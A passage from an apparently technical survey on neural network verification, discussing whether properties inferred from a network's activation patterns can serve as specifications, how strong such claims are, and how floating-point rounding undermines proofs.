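that is, whether the system meets the specification while it operates in that environment. A verifier takes all three as given. Property inference takes the network and a postcondition, and searches for an environment in which the postcondition holds. Read this way, an inferred precondition is an operating limit, like the maximum load of a lift. It can be very useful to know, but it does not say how much the lift ought to carry.

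A complete specification is usually impossible to write because, as *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out, people use deep learning precisely when they cannot specify the function they want. The paper instead recommends partial specifications, which state conditions that any correct network must meet.

Seshia's list of specifications includes robustness, relations between inputs and outputs, fairness, monotonicity, and invariance to geometric transformations. Even before anyone trains a network, a bank can require that a higher income never lowers a credit score.

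Robustness is hard to specify. A series of small changes can turn any picture of a 1 into any picture of a 7, so if a specification required every image to have the same label as all images very close to it, a network would have to give both pictures the same label. The requirement therefore has to be restricted to some images. The natural choice is the inputs that the network will actually receive, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the *data manifold*, but nobody has a formula for the data manifold of handwritten digits. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggested getting specifications from the training data by studying how the examples are distributed in the input space.

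### What the proofs have in common

The table compares the main kinds of inferred property. "Observed" means that only data or random samples support the rule.

| Postcondition | What the precondition fixes | How it is found | Proved or observed | Coverage | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" | neurons in the first five layers | decision tree, then the states of data points | proved | 5,532 of 384,221 data points | 300 neurons |
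| Label is 1 | neurons in all layers | counting states over the class | proved | 84% of test images of a 1 | 1,024 or 1,536 neurons |
| Label is 0, 1 or 4 (one pattern each) | 480–506 neurons | dropping neurons while the proof holds | proved | 97–99% of the digit's test images | 1,024 neurons |
| Label stays the same under noise | inequalities on the pixels | bounding and splitting | proved; coverage estimated | 75% of the region around one image at noise 0.08 | image classifiers |
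| Label is 5 | ranges for pixels and ten neurons | decision tree | proved in a box | 78% of correctly classified 5s satisfy the rule; share in the box unknown | small convolutional network |
| Same label as one input (anchors) | a few input features | sampling | observed | from 1.1% to 28.6% of test cases in two examples | any classifier |
| Centre line is visible | four thresholds in one layer | decision tree on labelled images | observed | 100% of test images with a line | 24-layer taxiing network |
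| Prediction is wrong | thresholds in several layers | decision trees and a vote | observed | 10% of errors, 73% with balanced data | CIFAR-10 classifier |
| CLIP's answer is right | six of 263,168 values | decision tree | observed, and no better than guessing | 69% of right answers | CLIP |

The coverage figures can't be used to rank the methods because they have different denominators. The 98% is the share of a digit's images that a pattern covers, while the 75% is the share of the noise around one image that a polytope covers.

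The postconditions in all the proofs mention only the network's output. The rows about a visible line or a correct answer refer to the world outside the network, and none of them has a proof. For CLIP, size is part of the reason, but even for a network with four neurons, a verifier would not have the correct answers that a correctness rule refers to.

This is awkward, because requirements are mostly about the world. Let $A(x)$ mean "$x$ is an image of a 1" and let $\sigma_1$ be the verified pattern for 1. The engineer wants the left statement and has the right one:

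$$A(x) \Rightarrow \text{label } 1, \qquad\qquad \sigma_1(x) \Rightarrow \text{label } 1.$$

To infer one from the other, she would need to know that every image of a 1 satisfies the pattern. Some test images of a 1 do not satisfy even the coarser pattern, and no finite test set could show that every image of a 1 satisfies a pattern.

### The case for calling a pattern a specification

Geng and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which people turn to machine learning because they can't define the task formally, but then need a formal definition to verify the result. They conclude that specifications have to be learned too. On this view, a small ball around a training image is already a learned specification, but a badly overfitted one, since it generalises to almost no other image. In their earlier paper, they proposed building specifications "directly on top of, instead of being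 agnostic to, the learned model."

The best argument for this is that the pattern supplies the missing restriction, a condition that a program can check and that most real images of a 1 satisfy. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate definition of the digit. A full definition would have to include every 1 and exclude everything else, and the proof does not show that the pattern does either.

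The pattern also contains information from thousands of labelled images, so it is not an arbitrary fact about the network. It rarely conflicts with the human labels of test images.

### The case against

However, a network cannot fail a test derived from its own behaviour. Once a verifier has proved that the pattern $\sigma_1$ implies the label 1, the network passes, whatever mistakes it makes elsewhere. If it labels an image of a 1 as a 7, that image does not satisfy the pattern. An unrelated network cannot fail the test either, because the pattern refers to neurons that only the original network has. A fine-tuned copy keeps the same neurons and could fail. Still, a property that so few networks can violate does little of what people want from a specification.

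For Geng and colleagues, a perfect pattern for a digit is one that an image of that digit satisfies exactly when the network labels it correctly. A perfect pattern for the digit 1 would therefore exclude every image of a 1 that the network mislabels.

They also sometimes use the pattern to judge the data. After finding test images whose human label conflicts with the pattern, they suggest that excluding such "noisy samples" would achieve their ideal, in which all images of a digit satisfy the same pattern. But by their own counts, at the threshold where the patterns no longer overlap, 2,185 of the 10,000 test images fail to satisfy the pattern of their own digit, and it isn't plausible that more than a fifth of MNIST is mislabelled. Even for the few images whose label does look wrong, a person has to decide whether it is.

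The alternative is to learn the specification from somewhere else. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a network $f$ that steers a car from camera images. Nobody can write a formula for a stop sign, so a second network $g$ learns to recognise stop signs, and a requirement can then take the form

$$g(x) = \text{stop sign} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

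The paper calls $g$ a *specification network*. It requires $g$ to have a different training dataset from $f$, and preferably a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. It also suggests that regulators could provide such networks as references. Since $g$ also makes mistakes, a proof about $f$ is only as reliable as $g$, but $f$ can still fail the check against $g$. An activation pattern is not independent in this way, since it comes from the same weights, and usually the same data, as the network it is used to check.

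This is a problem for some uses of mined rules. Gopinath and colleagues list automatic labelling of test images among the applications of Prophecy, with the rules providing the "ground truth". Rules mined for correct predictions have at least been checked against the true labels of the training images. But if a new image satisfies a rule for the wrong label and the network gives it that label, the wrong answer will pass the test.

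In the NNrepair experiments, repair helped far less when it targeted inferred patterns than when it targeted the true labels. This may reflect a drawback of using inferred patterns in place of specifications, although the two repairs also changed different layers.

### When the right answer is unknown

The Prophecy paper has an example where the switch from a requirement to a description happens in plain sight. The network estimates how loud an aircraft wing section is, as a scaled sound pressure level, from the frequency, the air speed, the angle of attack and two measures of size and thickness. Its mean absolute error on the training data is 0.192. Gopinath and colleagues wanted rules for inputs on which the estimate is close to the true value:

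$$P:\quad |F(x) - \text{true}(x)| < 0.192.$$

They could mine such rules but not prove them, because the true values are known for the training data and not for every other input in the region. So for the proof they used a different postcondition, where min and max are the smallest and largest output values among the training inputs that satisfy the rule:

$$P':\quad \text{min} - 0.192 < F(x) < \text{max} + 0.192.$$

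$P'$ no longer requires the estimate to be accurate. Suppose the values range from 1 to 3. If the true level for an input is 1 and the network returns 3, $P'$ holds even though the error is more than ten times the tolerance. Gopinath and colleagues call this range a "desirable valid output region", but it is desirable only in that it contains the training outputs. They report no result for the proof.

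A proof of $P'$ would still rule out extreme outputs between the training points. An expert could strengthen this result by vouching that the true level stays between min and max throughout the region, in which case the error is below $(\text{max} - \text{min}) + 0.192$. That is a decent guarantee for a region where the values span only 0.1. The specification is then the expert's statement about the true level, which is based on knowledge of acoustics.

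The tolerance has a similar problem because it is the network's own average error, so a worse network would get a more lenient standard. An engineer would instead choose the tolerance according to how accurate the noise estimate has to be.

### Four strengths of claim

Papers on inferred properties often say that a rule "holds". This can mean at least four things.

The weakest standard for an inferred rule is that no training example violates it. All of Prophecy's rules meet this standard by construction, but on new data, the precision of its three rules for digits and its rules for CLIP's right and wrong answers ranges from 36% to 100%.

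It means more if no held-out example violates the rule. Suppose the rule is wrong for a fraction $p$ of the inputs that satisfy it. The chance that $n$ independent cases show no failure is $(1-p)^n$, and

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a property has no failures in $n$ independent test cases, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Only cases that satisfy the precondition count. If Prophecy's rule for 5 was tested on the usual 10,000 MNIST images, about 690 of them satisfied its precondition and none was a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.4%. The bound applies to inputs like the test images, not to inputs chosen by an attacker. Neighbouring frames of one video would not count as independent cases.

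The bound also fails if someone used the same cases to choose the rule. If 1,000 candidate rules are each wrong 5% of the time and each is tested on 60 cases, about 46 will pass every test by luck. Quoting $3/60$ for those 46 would put their failure rates below 5%, when they are all exactly 5%. With worse candidates, the error would be larger. The simplest remedy is a fresh test set. Otherwise, the numerator has to grow with the number of candidates, to about 10 for 1,000 of them.

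A proof over a box covers every point in it, including points that no dataset contains. Whether this makes it more useful than a test depends on the box. In the four-neuron network, the false rule "if N11 is on, class 1 wins" can be proved within its box, although a small random test would usually find a counterexample. The proof guarantees that an attacker cannot break the rule inside the box, but the test is a better guide to whether the rule holds in general.

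Only a proof for every input that satisfies the precondition implies the other three. The pattern for the digit 1 and the patterns for the four-neuron network have such proofs. But a stronger proof does not make a description a requirement. For example, the function is wrong even though "the result is 28, 30 or 31" holds for every input.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

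Even a proved property may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines networks as "graphs of operations over real numbers", and most proofs follow this definition, but a computer rounds after almost every operation.

A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ has an exact output of 1 when $x_1 = x_3 = 100{,}000{,}000$ and $x_2 = 1$. Single precision, a common 32-bit number format in machine learning, can represent only multiples of 8 near 100 million. A program that adds from left to right therefore rounds away the 1 and gets 0, so the neuron is off in the program but on in a proof that uses exact arithmetic. If the program subtracts $x_3$ from $x_1$ first, it gets the right answer. Two machines that add in different orders can therefore get different results from the same network.

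Networks normally work with much smaller numbers, but the gaps do not vanish. Just above 1 they are about 0.0000001, and the rounding errors can add up over hundreds of terms. These errors rarely matter unless two scores are almost equal or a neuron is very close to switching. The usual defence is to prove that the right class's score exceeds its rivals' scores by a margin greater than the largest possible rounding error.

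A margin on the scores is not enough for activation patterns, because the program must also check whether an input satisfies the precondition. The mined pattern for the digit 1 in the four-layer network fixes 745 neurons, and rounding could put an input on the wrong side of any neuron's boundary. The program would then apply the proof to an input that the proof does not cover. A range for an input variable avoids this problem because the program only has to compare two stored numbers.

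The mismatch can also make a network look worse than it is. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels per pixel, but a verifier usually allows any value in between, so a counterexample may need a brightness that these images cannot contain.

Prophecy learns its rules from a model in one file format, and Marabou checks them on a copy in another, ONNX. When the layer names differ, the user supplies a list that matches them. If the list is wrong or the conversion changes the computation, the proof does not apply to the network in use. Even a correct proof about a network does not establish that the whole system is safe, as the flights into a near collision showed. Seshia therefore separates specifications for a machine-learning component from those for the system around it.

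### Where inferred properties help with specification

Inferred properties are least controversial when used inside a proof. When a layer pattern splits an ACAS Xu proof in two, a person has written the requirement $A \Rightarrow B$, and the pattern does not appear in the proved statement. A badly chosen pattern wastes computing time but cannot lead to a proof of a false requirement.

Another use is to give experts something to judge. People often find it easier to say whether a concrete statement is right than to think of it. Alongside the "clear of conflict" examples, Gopinath and colleagues list this property of the collision-avoidance network among those that experts validated:

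$$\text{range} = 499, \quad -0.314 \le \theta \le -3.14, \quad -3.14 \le \psi \le 0,$$

$$100 \le v_{own} \le 571, \quad 0 \le v_{int} \le 150 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{strong left}.$$

An intruder only 150 metres away, on one side of the drone, is a good reason for a hard turn. But as printed, the condition on $\theta$ is impossible, because no number is both at least −0.314 and at most −3.14. The statement is therefore true of every network, since it applies to no input. The two bounds are probably swapped, and the experts presumably judged the intended version. Since a formal statement can look sensible and still apply to no input, someone should check that at least one input meets the precondition before anyone approves it.

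Once an expert accepts a property as a requirement, its origin in the network no longer matters, and the next version of the network is wrong if it violates that requirement. The weakness of this approach is that experts see only the properties the tool extracts. A hurried reviewer could easily approve "28, 30 or 31" as the possible numbers of days in a month, and no mined rule will describe a situation that never appeared in the data.

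Inferred properties can also record how a network behaved before retraining. Rules about neurons are poorly suited to this, because neuron 31 may do something quite different in the new network. Conditions on the inputs carry over, and a verifier can check them again on the new weights. Checking whether the old and new networks agree throughout a region is harder, because the query involves both networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that VNN-LIB, the standard query language for verifiers, could express properties of only one network at a time. One workaround is to combine the two networks into a larger one that outputs the difference between their results.

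If an old property fails on the new network, the behaviour has changed, and someone has to find out whether it is better or worse. For example, a programmer who corrects a calendar program by adding leap years will break the recorded rule about the length of February, even though the new behaviour is right.
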